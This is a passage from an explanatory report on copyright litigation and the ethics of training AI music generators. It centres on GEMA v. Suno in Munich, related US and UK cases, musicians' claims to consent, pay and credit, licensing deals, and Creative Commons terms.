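Suno also argued that a copy must be precisely identifiable and that nobody has a "parameter player" to read a song out of the weights. It based the first point on EU case law about whether something is identifiable enough to count as a work. The judges noted that the leading case concerned the taste of a spreadable cheese, which was not the issue before them.

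Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* reports that some copyright experts reject the idea that models store works. They argue that a model holds information in scattered pieces and assembles an output only in response to a prompt. The MP3 comparison has a weakness, since an MP3 player produces the same song every time and doesn't need the lyrics as input.

GEMA's prompts contained no notes, and random choices would be very unlikely to reproduce a long melody, so the weights must have supplied most of the information about the notes in Suno's versions. This is a good argument that the weights contain the passages that match. It doesn't prove that they hold a whole song, but the court required only a recognisable part.

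The judges refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on memorisation, saying the company had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster expects an appeal to focus on the finding that the prompts were simple and open-ended.

### The mining exception and stream ripping

The Munich court accepted that the general text-and-data-mining exception can cover copies a developer makes to assemble a training set. It held that the exception does not cover a memorised song, because keeping the song in the weights serves no further analysis. Advocate General Szpunar's view that the exception generally covers training need not conflict with this, since the court was concerned with what remains in the model after training.

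They added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. This rule is demanding because a developer may be unable to predict which of ten million songs its model will memorise, and one memorised song could make an otherwise permitted training run unlawful, at least for that song.

Suno's stream ripping gave the court a separate ground for refusing the exception. The judges considered YouTube's rolling cipher an effective technical measure. Although people can listen to the songs on YouTube for free, Suno lacked lawful access because it bypassed the cipher to download them. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court also treated the cipher as an access control under section 1201, rejecting the argument that Suno makes in Massachusetts.

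### Who is liable for the outputs

Suno argued that GEMA, as the user, was responsible for the songs it had requested. The court held Suno liable because Suno had chosen the training data, designed the models and caused the memorisation, while the prompts did not specify the music. The court also refused Suno the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content, because it treated songs made by Suno's models as Suno's own content.

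GEMA lost its claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public, which in German law means that people can reach a work at a time they choose. The judges thought someone who might need 176 attempts couldn't do that. But they found that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public, both through the outputs and by offering the generator at all. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that the mere possibility of access was enough for this right.

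Holding Suno liable for offering the generator goes further than holding it liable for particular songs, because a rights holder may then have a claim before any ordinary user has produced an infringing track.

Suno said in its defense that its filters block the exact wording of protected lyrics. GEMA replied that the filters weren't in place when it sued and that they address only outputs. A filter may stop a model from reproducing "Forever Young", but it doesn't remove the song from the weights.

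### How a German court judged training in the United States

German courts don't usually hear claims about copying in America, but a special rule lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. The lawmakers who drafted it in the 1960s gave the example of a promoter who infringed in one town after another. The Munich court applied the rule internationally. Reed Smith (2026) points out that publishers and record labels can't use it, so Universal couldn't rely on it to sue in Munich as GEMA did.

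The judges applied US law to the training and found that all four factors weighed against fair use. They distinguished Anthropic's and Meta's victories over authors because nobody in those cases had shown outputs that copied the books, whereas simple prompts to Suno had produced recognisable versions of the songs. Section 114(b), which permits imitation of sound recordings, did not help Suno because GEMA was suing over compositions.

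The court's reasoning on market harm is weaker. According to PPC Land, the court noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 and thought the effect on the market would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a similar song. But that rate comes from people who pasted in the complete lyrics of a famous song. GEMA says users commonly do this, citing forum posts and social media, and Suno denies it. If few users do, the visitor count is weak evidence of lost sales.

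The judges limited their conclusion to models that memorise, and said that not all models do. An American court could accept their findings about these six songs and still need different evidence for the labels' thousands of recordings, especially because the labels aren't currently alleging infringing outputs.

### What Suno has to do

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in models in Germany, offering a generator that contains them to the German public, and reproducing or communicating the infringing versions. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000.

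Suno must also pay damages, which the court has not yet set, and disclose the extent of its infringement and the revenue from it. These two orders exclude "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", for which GEMA sought only an injunction. One of the three writers hadn't signed GEMA's agreement on AI rights, and German law lets the other two seek an injunction without him. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may announce the result in a quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* newspaper at Suno's expense.

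The judgment isn't final. Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno said in August it was considering its options, including an appeal. On the day of the ruling, King (2026) described it as not yet enforceable, but the judgment lets GEMA enforce it provisionally by posting security of €150,000 for each of the four prohibitions. The immediate effect may be modest because Suno has since said it would retire its older models.

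In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its general counsel, Kai Welp, said recent research suggests that these cases are "just the tip of the iceberg". That may be true of Suno, but research on other models is mixed. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, for example, found few memorised stems beyond those its system had already credited as sources.

### Lyrics in ChatGPT and pictures in Stable Diffusion

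The same Munich chamber had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts, and that the court again held the company responsible instead of the user. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing the original with such an output can be enough to prove memorisation.

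The comparison was easier with ChatGPT because lyrics can be checked word for word, and ChatGPT produced words that the user hadn't supplied. With Suno, GEMA entered the lyrics and Suno generated the music, so the judges had to work out which features came from the prompt and how similar two melodies were. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, whose decision will probably affect Suno too.

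A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court of England and Wales reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accused the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion of copying its pictures. It dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that anyone who brought the model into the country was importing an "infringing copy". The court found that Stable Diffusion's weights don't store copies of the training pictures, so the model couldn't be an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 10 November 2026.

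The English and German rulings rested on different evidence. GEMA gave the German court outputs that closely followed particular songs, whereas the English court found no memorisation in the model before it. A model may memorise some works and not others, so both courts could be right about the facts. The courts may still disagree about the law if a British court considers a model that can reproduce a picture but contains no identifiable file of it.

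If the weights contain a copy of a song, every server that stores the model also stores a copy of the song. A company that only hosts the model could then infringe, even if someone else trained it lawfully in another country. Filtering the outputs wouldn't remove the copy, so the developer might have to retrain the model without the song, license the song, or withdraw the model from markets where it infringes.

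If the weights contain no copy, a song's owner has to prove either unlawful copying during training or an infringing output. A company that trained abroad and filtered its outputs well would face much less risk under European copyright law. The owner would also have less leverage in negotiations, because adding a filter costs far less than training a new model.

Proof would be expensive even under the Munich approach, because a claimant must make the case for each song separately. GEMA had well-known songs, staff to enter hundreds of prompts and Suno's admission that it had trained on those songs. A little-known songwriter may have none of these.

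### Output claims in Massachusetts and Denmark

The country singer Tony Justice is trying to bring such a claim for independent musicians. His complaint against Suno lists about 100 outputs that resemble existing songs, but those songs all belong to other people. Suno asked the court to dismiss the claim that its outputs are unauthorised adaptations of the plaintiffs' music, arguing that the plaintiffs hadn't identified a single infringing track.

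On 20 August 2026, Judge Saylor let the claim proceed to discovery. He wrote that plaintiffs don't always have to produce the infringing work at this stage. He found it plausible that Suno had also generated songs substantially similar to the plaintiffs' songs, given the other examples and what Suno's chief executive had said about the model's ability to replicate real artists' songs.

Suno suggested that the plaintiffs could use its generator to look for copies. Saylor replied that what they can generate now is a different question from what Suno has ever generated. A company can add filters or replace a model after the infringement, so records of past outputs, if Suno kept them, would be better evidence.

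The plaintiffs will still need those records or something like them. Models seem more likely to memorise songs that appear many times in the training data. Copies of famous songs are therefore weak evidence that Suno also copied Justice's "Last of the Cowboys", despite its eight million streams. Outputs that merely sound like Justice's kind of country music would show that Suno imitated a style. Saylor hasn't ruled that any output infringes, and he can decide the adaptation claim without deciding whether Suno's weights contain copies.

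Music Business Worldwide reports that Koda, the Danish collecting society, has a separate case against Suno in Copenhagen. Denmark must follow the same EU directive on reproduction as Germany, but its judges can reject the Munich court's view of what a model contains.

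## The ethical dispute over consent, pay and credit

Whether a copy is lawful doesn't settle whether it wrongs anyone. Suppose Mirela Voss, the invented singer of "Salt Road", sold the recording to a label years ago. If the label licenses it for training without telling Voss or the cellist, it breaks no copyright law, but both musicians have some reason to feel used. If Voss downloads the song from YouTube to train a small model of the singer's own voice, the label could sue, though it's hard to say what Voss has done wrong.

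Musicians, unions and researchers object that developers didn't ask the musicians for permission, pay them or credit them, and that the resulting products compete with them. None of these objections depends on how the courts rule.

### Consent and the comparison with human learning

Musicians who put a song online agree to let people hear it, but not to let a company build a product from it. Their voice or style may have taken them decades to develop. One producer interviewed for *MixAssist* (2025), a dataset for AI mixing assistants, described sounding very much like someone else as a way to "steal", and disliked it being done "without consent".

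An opt-out doesn't fully answer this objection. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that an opt-out amounts to "opt-in by default". Musicians can't find every copy of a song online or keep track of every AI company, and opting out comes too late once a model has trained on the song. A second model may then train on the first one's output, which makes the original musicians untraceable. The researchers work for Sony AI, a sister company of the label suing Suno and Udio, but their practical points hold regardless of their employer.

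The best reply to the demand for consent is that people also learn from recordings without asking. Guitarists work out Buddy Guy's solos from records, and nobody expects them to get his permission. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about a similar comparison with schoolchildren, but they were deciding a legal question about market harm. Whether the comparison works as an ethical argument depends on how much several differences between a guitarist and Suno matter.

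Copying is probably not the important difference between training a music generator and a person learning from recordings. A teenager who tapes songs off the radio to practise also makes copies, and few musicians would feel wronged by that.

Scale matters more. The leaked Suno code lists 381,813 hours of audio, which would take a person listening three hours a day almost 350 years to hear. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union, also contrasts a listener who hears one recording at a time with software that collects millions. But scale alone doesn't make learning wrong, because a model trained on ten million songs may take less from each than a tribute singer takes from one.

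Most guitarists also give something back to other musicians by buying records or concert tickets, naming their influences and letting younger players learn from them. Performers probably earn nothing from a file saved with yt-dlp, and Suno doesn't let musicians study its model the way they can study a record. The comparison with a guitarist is a better fit for a university team that publishes its model than for Suno.

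Requiring people to get permission to learn from music would also mean policing what they remember and play. This reason to leave human learning alone doesn't apply to companies, because a rule about which files they may download doesn't intrude on anyone's mind.

The comparison supports the view that nobody owns a style. Country singers aren't wronged merely because a model has learned what country music sounds like. But the comparison doesn't show that a company may take their recordings without asking.

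### Pay and the cost of a licence-only rule

Suno needs recordings as much as it needs engineers and electricity, which it pays for. One producer in *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025), a small user study, wanted artists to be paid each time a developer uses their data. Another, interviewed for *MixAssist*, suggested royalties for everyone who contributed, as with album sales. Suno raised more than $400 million in one funding round, so it can hardly argue that it lacks the money to pay.

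A rule that allows only licensed training could favour owners of large catalogues and rich developers. If a developer paid $100 million a year, divided equally among ten million songs, each song would earn $10. A songwriter with 12 songs would get $120, and a company with a million songs would get $10 million. A startup or university that couldn't raise $100 million couldn't train a comparable model, so the rule might protect Suno from new competitors.

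Dividing the money by value instead of equally would be difficult because, as Hutiri and colleagues point out, a popular song isn't necessarily more useful to a model.

These are good reasons to design payment carefully, but they don't make it fair to pay nothing. The songwriter would presumably rather have $120 than nothing, and lawmakers could exempt non-commercial research to spare the university.

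### Credit and the need for open data

Session musicians often get their next job because someone saw their name on a record, but a generator's users don't see the names of the musicians whose recordings trained it. The lack of credit also weakens musicians' claims to consent and pay, since they can't refuse or ask for money if they can't find out that a developer used their recordings. Producers interviewed for *MixAssist* wanted developers to be open about their sources, and one valued AI systems that cite their sources, even imperfectly.

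Researchers can answer that they need open data, and that demanding permission for everything encourages secrecy, because a team that lists its recordings makes it easier for the owners to sue. In *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) graded 16 music generators on openness and found that only Stable Audio Open had fully open training data. Moûsai fell short even though its developers published the code they used to collect their data. In a survey of 110 people linked to music-computing research, the median respondent gave open training data the top mark for relevance. But rights holders own much of that data, so researchers often can't share it.

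Some research would be nearly impossible if it required permission. For *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025), a publicly funded team broke the terms of Suno and Udio by collecting data on songs that people had made with them. The researchers argue that this doesn't make their work illegal or unethical, and they rely on EU copyright law. They published links to the songs but not the dataset. Their ethical case is strong, because nobody could study Suno independently if Suno could veto the study.

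However, studying music is different from releasing a model that generates more of it. Some models also need little data. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* describes playable digital instruments trained on hours of sound rather than tens of thousands of hours. One musician could record enough to train such an instrument. The need for open data therefore justifies some copying without permission, but it is a weaker justification for copying to build a general-purpose generator.

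### Competition from a product built on one's own work

The complaint that musicians' own recordings helped build music generators is stronger than the complaint about competition, since musicians have always had to compete with newcomers. *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Krystle Delgado, a lawyer organising independent musicians against Suno and Udio, says on the campaign's website that they oppose companies that built AI on stolen music, not AI itself.

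The best reply is that generators let more people make music. Suno had 100 million "music makers" when it settled with Warner, according to TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*. That number doesn't show how many still use Suno, but plenty of people who can't play an instrument or afford a studio have now made a song, and many of these songs probably take no work from a professional. Schneider and colleagues gave the same reason for building Moûsai, which they hoped would let "the broader public" compose through text.

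But a generator trained with permission could offer the same benefit. The reply is therefore a good defence of music generators but a weaker defence of training them without a licence, unless licensed models turn out to be much worse or more expensive.

### Evidence that musicians are losing work or income

The best public counts of generated tracks come from Deezer, which runs software to detect them. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day in October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent in 2025.

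The law firm Venable (2026) explains that fake plays divert money from legitimate musicians because streaming services divide their revenue based on plays. A fraudster can upload thousands of tracks and have bots play them. Deezer withholds royalties for the fake streams it detects.

If the 85 percent figure applies to current streams, genuine listening to generated music is 0.15 to 0.45 percent of the total. This is consistent with what Universal's Michael Nash told investors, which was less than 0.5 percent.

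Generators didn't create streaming fraud either. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8 percent of all streams on the platform in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if generated tracks had 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fake, they would account for less than a third of the fraud.

Deezer's numbers may understate listening elsewhere, because Deezer keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one generated track in their playlists. However, one track in a library of hundreds would account for little listening. Deezer sells its detection software, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but it describes the effect on royalties on its own service as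 "minimal".

Forecasts are much gloomier. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, commissioned a study from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that 24 percent of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. That would be €4 billion in 2028 and a total of €10 billion from 2023 to 2028, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Market for Gen AI outputs to be worth over 16bn annually*.

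Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators* explains that "music creators" here means songwriters, so the figures leave out performers' losses on recordings. It adds that sharing AI revenue with songwriters could offset some of the loss.

The consultants based their assumptions on market data, comparisons and interviews with industry experts, including people from collecting societies and technology companies (CISAC's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual*). They projected that AI music would take 20 percent of streaming revenue by 2028 (MusicRadar's *By 2028, AI music is projected to account for 20%*). That already looks doubtful, because AI music still has at most 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and most of those are unpaid. The forecast could be more accurate for other income, such as fees for background music, where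 customers may care less who made it.

*AI and Music* reports that in late 2023, 71 percent of 14,795 members of the German and French collecting societies, GEMA and SACEM, feared that AI could leave music creators unable to live from their work. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 members of the public, 69 percent thought fully generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Neither survey measured lost income, and the musicians answered before Suno released the versions at issue in Munich.

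None of this evidence isolates the effect of unlicensed training, which is also a problem for the legal theory of market dilution. The evidence bears on the complaint about competition, but the complaints about consent, pay and credit would remain even if no musician lost any income.

### Whose consent counts when a label owns the recording

Hutiri and colleagues point out that a single track may involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and a musician whose work the producer sampled. A developer usually needs legal permission from the label and the publisher, but it's less clear that their permission is ethically enough.

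A label can argue that the musicians sold their rights and left it with the risk that nobody would buy the record. Someone who sells a house doesn't get to approve the tenants. But a singer who signed a contract in 1972 could not have imagined a music generator. And unlike selling another copy of the album, licensing a recording for training may help create a substitute for the singer.

If all twelve people who played on a song had a veto, one refusal would cost the other eleven their share of any licence fee. Notice and a share of the money therefore seem more workable for session musicians, though a veto makes more sense for a lead singer whose voice listeners would recognise. Universal lets artists opt in or out of training, according to Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), but a choice offered to featured artists does little for session musicians.

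The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) is trying to get notice and pay for session musicians. It sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026, after Universal had settled with Udio and Warner had settled with both Udio and Suno. In July it amended the suit to name two Warner labels instead of their parent company. In its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, the AFM (2026) alleges that the labels licensed members' recordings "without compensation or credit" and refused to say which ones. It also quotes the labels' 2024 warning that Suno and Udio were "replacing the work of human artists".

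This case concerns a contract, not copyright. Article 21(a) of the union's agreement with the labels covers recordings made since January 1954. If a label uses one for a purpose outside the agreement, it must tell the union and pay the musicians what another of the union's agreements would require for a recording made for that purpose. For example, a label that reused an old recording in another medium would pay the rates in the union's agreement for that medium, if it had one.

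No such agreement seems to exist for training AI. Universal therefore calls the contract article "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Warner accuses the union of using the court to gain an advantage in negotiations. The two sides are negotiating their next agreement, and AI is central to the talks.

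The labels have a reasonable argument about the amount of pay. Other paragraphs of Article 21 give musicians a percentage of licensing revenue for certain uses, such as video games, so the two sides could have specified one elsewhere in the article if they had wanted to. The union's demand for information looks easier to satisfy, because a label can list the recordings it licensed without knowing how much the musicians should get. But if the article doesn't cover AI at all, Universal's reading could defeat that demand too.

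The labels argue that the union should bargain for AI pay instead of suing for it, so Houghton (2026) goes too far in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* by describing them as claiming that musicians are "entitled to nothing". Still, the labels had the musicians' losses in mind when they sued Suno and Udio, and they settled before agreeing what session players would get. In mid-September, Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' motions to dismiss the union's suit. If it continues, the labels may have to disclose the AI deals and the recordings they covered.

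When independent musicians own their work, a developer needs permission from only one person for each recording, but finding and contacting a million musicians takes more work than contacting Warner. Delgado says independent musicians have been left "without a seat at the table".

Independent musicians don't know whether developers used their music. The major labels inspected Suno's training data to look for their own recordings, although Boisvert writes that their suits don't demand disclosure of the data. The independent musicians' class actions seek a list that would include everyone else.

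### What research papers disclose

In the "Ethical Considerations" section of the Moûsai paper, Schneider and colleagues warn that the model's output may resemble copyrighted works, and suggest that anyone using the model outside research add a way to detect such resemblance. They acknowledge that generators could hurt musicians' livelihoods and want the model to "augment and inspire human creativity" instead of replacing it.

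The students don't discuss whether the musicians on the roughly 50,000 recordings they set out to collect had agreed to this use, or would have. The omission is awkward because they promise to respect "the rights and values of all stakeholders". A fuller statement could have explained why they didn't ask, what would happen to the files and whether a musician could have a song removed. The answers might have been good, since a student project can't easily contact thousands of performers.

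Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, praise Moûsai's openness about its data but criticise the team for defending the copying as legal without discussing its implications. They also reviewed other papers:

| Papers | Total | With an ethics statement | What the statements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIR 2024, a music-computing conference | 133 | 37 | 29 discussed possible harms; 13 of those raised copyright infringement and 3 data scraping |
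| NIME 2024 and 2025, a conference on new musical instruments (AI-related papers only) | 50 | 49 | Mostly funding, conflicts of interest and consent from study participants |
| Prominent AI music papers from the previous five years | 25 | 13 | 7 discussed labour or economic effects, 6 legal acquisition of data and 2 copyright |

ISMIR made the statement optional and gave researchers an extra page for it. Those who used the page wrote 169 words on average. NIME requires a statement, which explains why nearly all its papers include one. But many researchers followed the wording of the guidelines, so the requirement didn't necessarily make them think about what they wrote.

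NeurIPS, a major AI conference, began requiring a broader impact statement in 2020, then reduced it to part of a checklist. Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to require a separate page for the statement and to show researchers good examples.

The categories in this review of ethics statements cover copyright, scraping and legal acquisition, but not the consent of recorded musicians, so even a careful review can miss that question. NIME's guidelines mention informed consent, but only for people who take part in a study, which doesn't include a singer whose voice is in the training data.

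Two papers from October 2026 show that practice still varies. *Does Notation Matter?* (2026) uses only training scores labelled as public domain or free of restrictions. It acknowledges that some labels are probably wrong, because an arrangement labelled as free may contain a song still under copyright. *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning* (2026) presents a model of individual pianists' styles and acknowledges that imitation without consent has harmed musicians, but its ethics statement leaves consent and attribution to "future work".

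### Cultural skew and traditional music

Training collections contain far more Western pop than most other music. *Missing Melodies* (2024) found large gaps in the coverage of music from the Global South (Africa, Latin America and much of Asia). Researchers from those regions contributed only 12.1 percent of the publications surveyed. Models trained on such data may handle unfamiliar rhythms and timbres badly, and the paper warns that they could further marginalize those regions' musical traditions.

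Schneider and colleagues give "African drums" as an example of the music Moûsai can generate, though Africa has many drumming traditions and their genre table has no category for any of them. They mention cultural appropriation as a concern at the start of their ethics statement but don't return to it.

Collecting more traditional music would reduce the skew, but it would also take more from communities that may not want a machine to imitate their music. Hutiri and colleagues note that many folk songs have no identifiable creator, and that the people who pass them on may not see them as anyone's property. Copyright offers these communities little protection, since an old song may have no owner who could refuse, opt out or sue.

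A recording of the song may belong to an archive that sent someone to record it in a village decades ago. The archive can legally license the recording, but it can't consent on the village's behalf. Asking the village is also difficult, because its singers may disagree and there may be nobody with the authority to speak for all of them. A developer could at least ask the people who still perform the music, explain what the model would do with it, and leave it out if they object.

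## Licensed and openly licensed training music

Developers can avoid most of these disputes by training on music they have permission to use. They can buy licences from labels, publishers or stock music libraries, or use music released under an open licence. Both options existed before the labels sued Suno and Udio.

### The settlements with Udio and Suno

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Udio has since signed deals with the publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Sony hasn't settled with either company. Its latest suit against Udio lists 30,117 recordings, as Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reports.

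The settlements differ most in what users can do with the songs they make. Udio accepted a "walled garden", in which users can't download songs or distribute them elsewhere. It turned off downloads when it announced the Universal deal, then gave users 48 hours to save their songs after many complained. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026), Udio promised to replace its general song generator with a service for remixing tracks by participating artists. Suno wants to offer remixes alongside its general generator, which is presumably why Universal has licensed only Udio.

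Labels care about downloads because a generated song can't earn royalties on Spotify until someone downloads it from the generator. Suno now limits how many songs subscribers can download each month, but the limit would have to be very low to make much difference. Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Even at ten downloads each per month, they could take 20 million songs, about seven times the number of generated tracks Deezer was receiving in October 2026. A limit may be more useful against fraudsters who upload thousands of songs.

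Constantin reports that Suno also agreed in the Warner settlement to retire its older models. Suno scheduled their retirement for 9 September 2026, the day it launched version 6.

Warner chose which of its music to supply for Suno's version 6. Jack Brody, the company's chief product officer, says the training data includes nothing from Universal or Sony. At launch, the licensed music seems to have come mainly from Warner, since Axios reports that Suno was still adding music from BMG and Believe.

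Artists' control over training varies by company. Believe says it includes only artists who consent. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno and Warner haven't disclosed whether Warner's artists could refuse. The opt-in that Suno advertises is for a later product that will let fans rework songs by artists who sign up, so a Warner singer could refuse to let fans remix a song that Suno has already used for training.

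Most of the financial terms are secret too. Suno says it shares part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute the money, but Brody declined to give Axios any figures. Outsiders also don't know how many songs Warner supplied, or whether Suno could keep using version 6 if the licence ended, which matters because removing a song from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a developer's servers.

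Some of the recordings Warner supplied may be of songs that belong to other publishers, although Warner could have avoided this by choosing songs its own publishing arm controls. The publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno and Bright Data three weeks before version 6 came out and has said it doesn't intend to settle.

### Other licensed generators

Suno could have started with stock music, which companies sell for use in advertisements and videos. Stamatiadis and colleagues note that researchers commonly train large music models on private collections from stock libraries such as Pond5 and AudioSparx. Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of licensed music, including tracks from Pond5. Stability AI trained Stable Audio on AudioSparx's catalogue and let the library's artists opt out.

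Stock libraries often control both the recording and the composition, so one contract can cover both. The leaked Suno code also lists music from Pond5, which suggests that Suno used a library that was already licensing its catalogue for AI training.

Developers can also license famous catalogues. ElevenLabs launched a music generator in August 2025 after making deals with Merlin and Kobalt. Klay, a startup, had deals with all three major labels by November of that year. Spotify is building a paid tool for fan-made covers and remixes, with licences from Universal and Merlin.

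These deals may weaken Suno's defence of its older models. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that Universal and Sony, in their second suit, cite Suno's own agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe as evidence of a market for AI licences.

### The dispute over Suno's version 6

The second suit also targets version 6, even though Suno says it didn't train the model on Universal's or Sony's recordings. The labels call version 6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They allege that their recordings still influenced it, by this route:

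1. Suno copied the recordings to train its older models.
2. The older models generated songs, and users showed which ones they preferred.
3. Suno trained version 6 on those songs and preferences.

The complaint calls this "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. The labels argue that this passes the value of their recordings to version 6 and only disguises the infringement. A podcast interview with Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, gives their argument some support. According to Schwarzkopp, he said that version 6 builds on the earlier versions' outputs and user data, as well as on what Suno learned from those versions.

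Suno says the claims are wrong on both the facts and the law. Brody says the company trained version 6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from earlier versions. Suno makes two songs for each prompt, and it told Music Business Worldwide that the "user data" records which one the user preferred. It says the data doesn't include audio that users uploaded.

That answer doesn't rule out training on songs the older models generated, because users didn't upload those. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports another statement, in which Suno says it used its community's creations and preferences. Suno's terms of service also let it use generated songs to improve its models. "From scratch" usually means that training began with random weights, so the phrase doesn't show where the training examples came from.

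How much version 6 learned from the older models depends on how Suno used the preferences. A choice between two songs carries at most one bit of information, so a million choices would fit into about 125 kilobytes, the size of eight seconds of ordinary MP3 audio.

A record that someone preferred song A to song B is useless without some information about the songs. Suno could have trained a separate program to predict which songs people like, then used that program to grade version 6's songs. Version 6 might then learn that listeners like a loud chorus without ever training on an older song. Or Suno could have trained version 6 directly on the songs users preferred, which could teach it melodies and vocal sounds from the older models.

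### Whether a new model inherits an old one's legal problems

The law has not settled whether an old model's infringement makes a new model infringing too. The "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine comes from criminal procedure, where US courts may exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. In copyright law, the question is instead whether Suno copied protected parts of the labels' recordings when it made version 6.

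In their 2024 case, the labels say they aren't currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringe. If an older model's song doesn't infringe, it's hard to see how training on it would copy a label's recording. Section 114(b) further weakens the labels' argument, because it allows imitations of a recording's sound.

Memorised songs are an exception. If an older model reproduced the melody of "Forever Young" and Suno trained version 6 on that output, Suno would have copied the composition again. This would support a publisher's claim more than a label's, unless the output also contained sounds from the original recording.

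The labels may have a better argument for a share of Suno's profits. Under US law, a copyright owner can claim an infringer's profits from the infringement instead of statutory damages. If preferences collected through the older models helped make version 6 popular, the labels could ask for part of its profits, even if Suno copied nothing of theirs while training it. They would have to show that the earlier infringement caused those profits.

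Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, but such an order wouldn't clearly cover a new model that contains none. In consumer protection cases, the US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models, including, in 2021, facial recognition models that the photo app Everalbum had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had trained on the photos themselves, though, so its models were more closely linked to the disputed material than version 6 is alleged to be.

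A rule that any help from an infringing model taints its successor would apply very widely. For example, Stamatiadis and colleagues used a language model to caption openly licensed music. If training that language model infringed copyright, every music generator trained on the captions might be tainted too. But if the taint never carried over, a company could train a model on unlicensed recordings, have it generate a million songs, and train a supposedly clean model on those.

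The most sensible test is probably how much protected material reaches the new model. By that test, Suno has a good case if it used only ratings and a weaker one if it trained on many songs from its older models. The training files for version 6 should show which it did. If the older songs contained an inaudible watermark, experts could also look for it in version 6's output, since watermarks in training audio have reappeared in songs generated by MusicGen.

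### What Creative Commons licences allow

Creative Commons licences are standard permissions that copyright owners can attach to their work. A songwriter who uses one lets everyone copy a song on the same terms, so a developer doesn't have to negotiate. The main conditions are:

| Condition | What it requires | How it might affect training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit the creator when sharing the work | Anyone who publishes a dataset should credit its tracks |
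| Non-commercial (NC) | Don't use the work mainly for commercial gain | A university study may qualify, but training a paid product wouldn't |
| Share-alike (SA) | Share adaptations under the same licence | The developer may have to license the model openly if it counts as an adaptation |
| No derivatives (ND) | Don't share adaptations | The developer may be unable to release the model if it counts as an adaptation |

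Copyright owners can combine Creative Commons conditions. BY-NC-ND, for example, requires attribution and allows neither commercial use nor derivatives. Owners can also use CC0 to give up as many of their rights as the law allows.

License conditions apply only when a developer needs permission to train on the music. If training is fair use, or if a European text and data mining exception covers it, the developer can ignore them. For example, a non-commercial condition wouldn't stop Suno from training on a song if American courts decided that such training is fair use.

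Whether the share-alike and no-derivatives conditions apply to a model depends on what the model contains, which was also at issue in the Munich case. A model that holds only general patterns probably isn't an adaptation of any one song. But if it has memorised a song, publishing the weights may also mean sharing the song, in which case the developer would have to credit the songwriter even under a simple attribution licence.

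Stamatiadis and colleagues left out music marked BY-NC-ND because such licences "do not allow modification of the original data". This reading is cautious, since version 4.0 of the licence lets people adapt the music privately for non-commercial purposes and forbids only sharing the adaptations. A university might be able to train on the music if it kept the model private, but that wouldn't help a team that wanted to publish its model.

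### The Internet Archive and Jamendo collections

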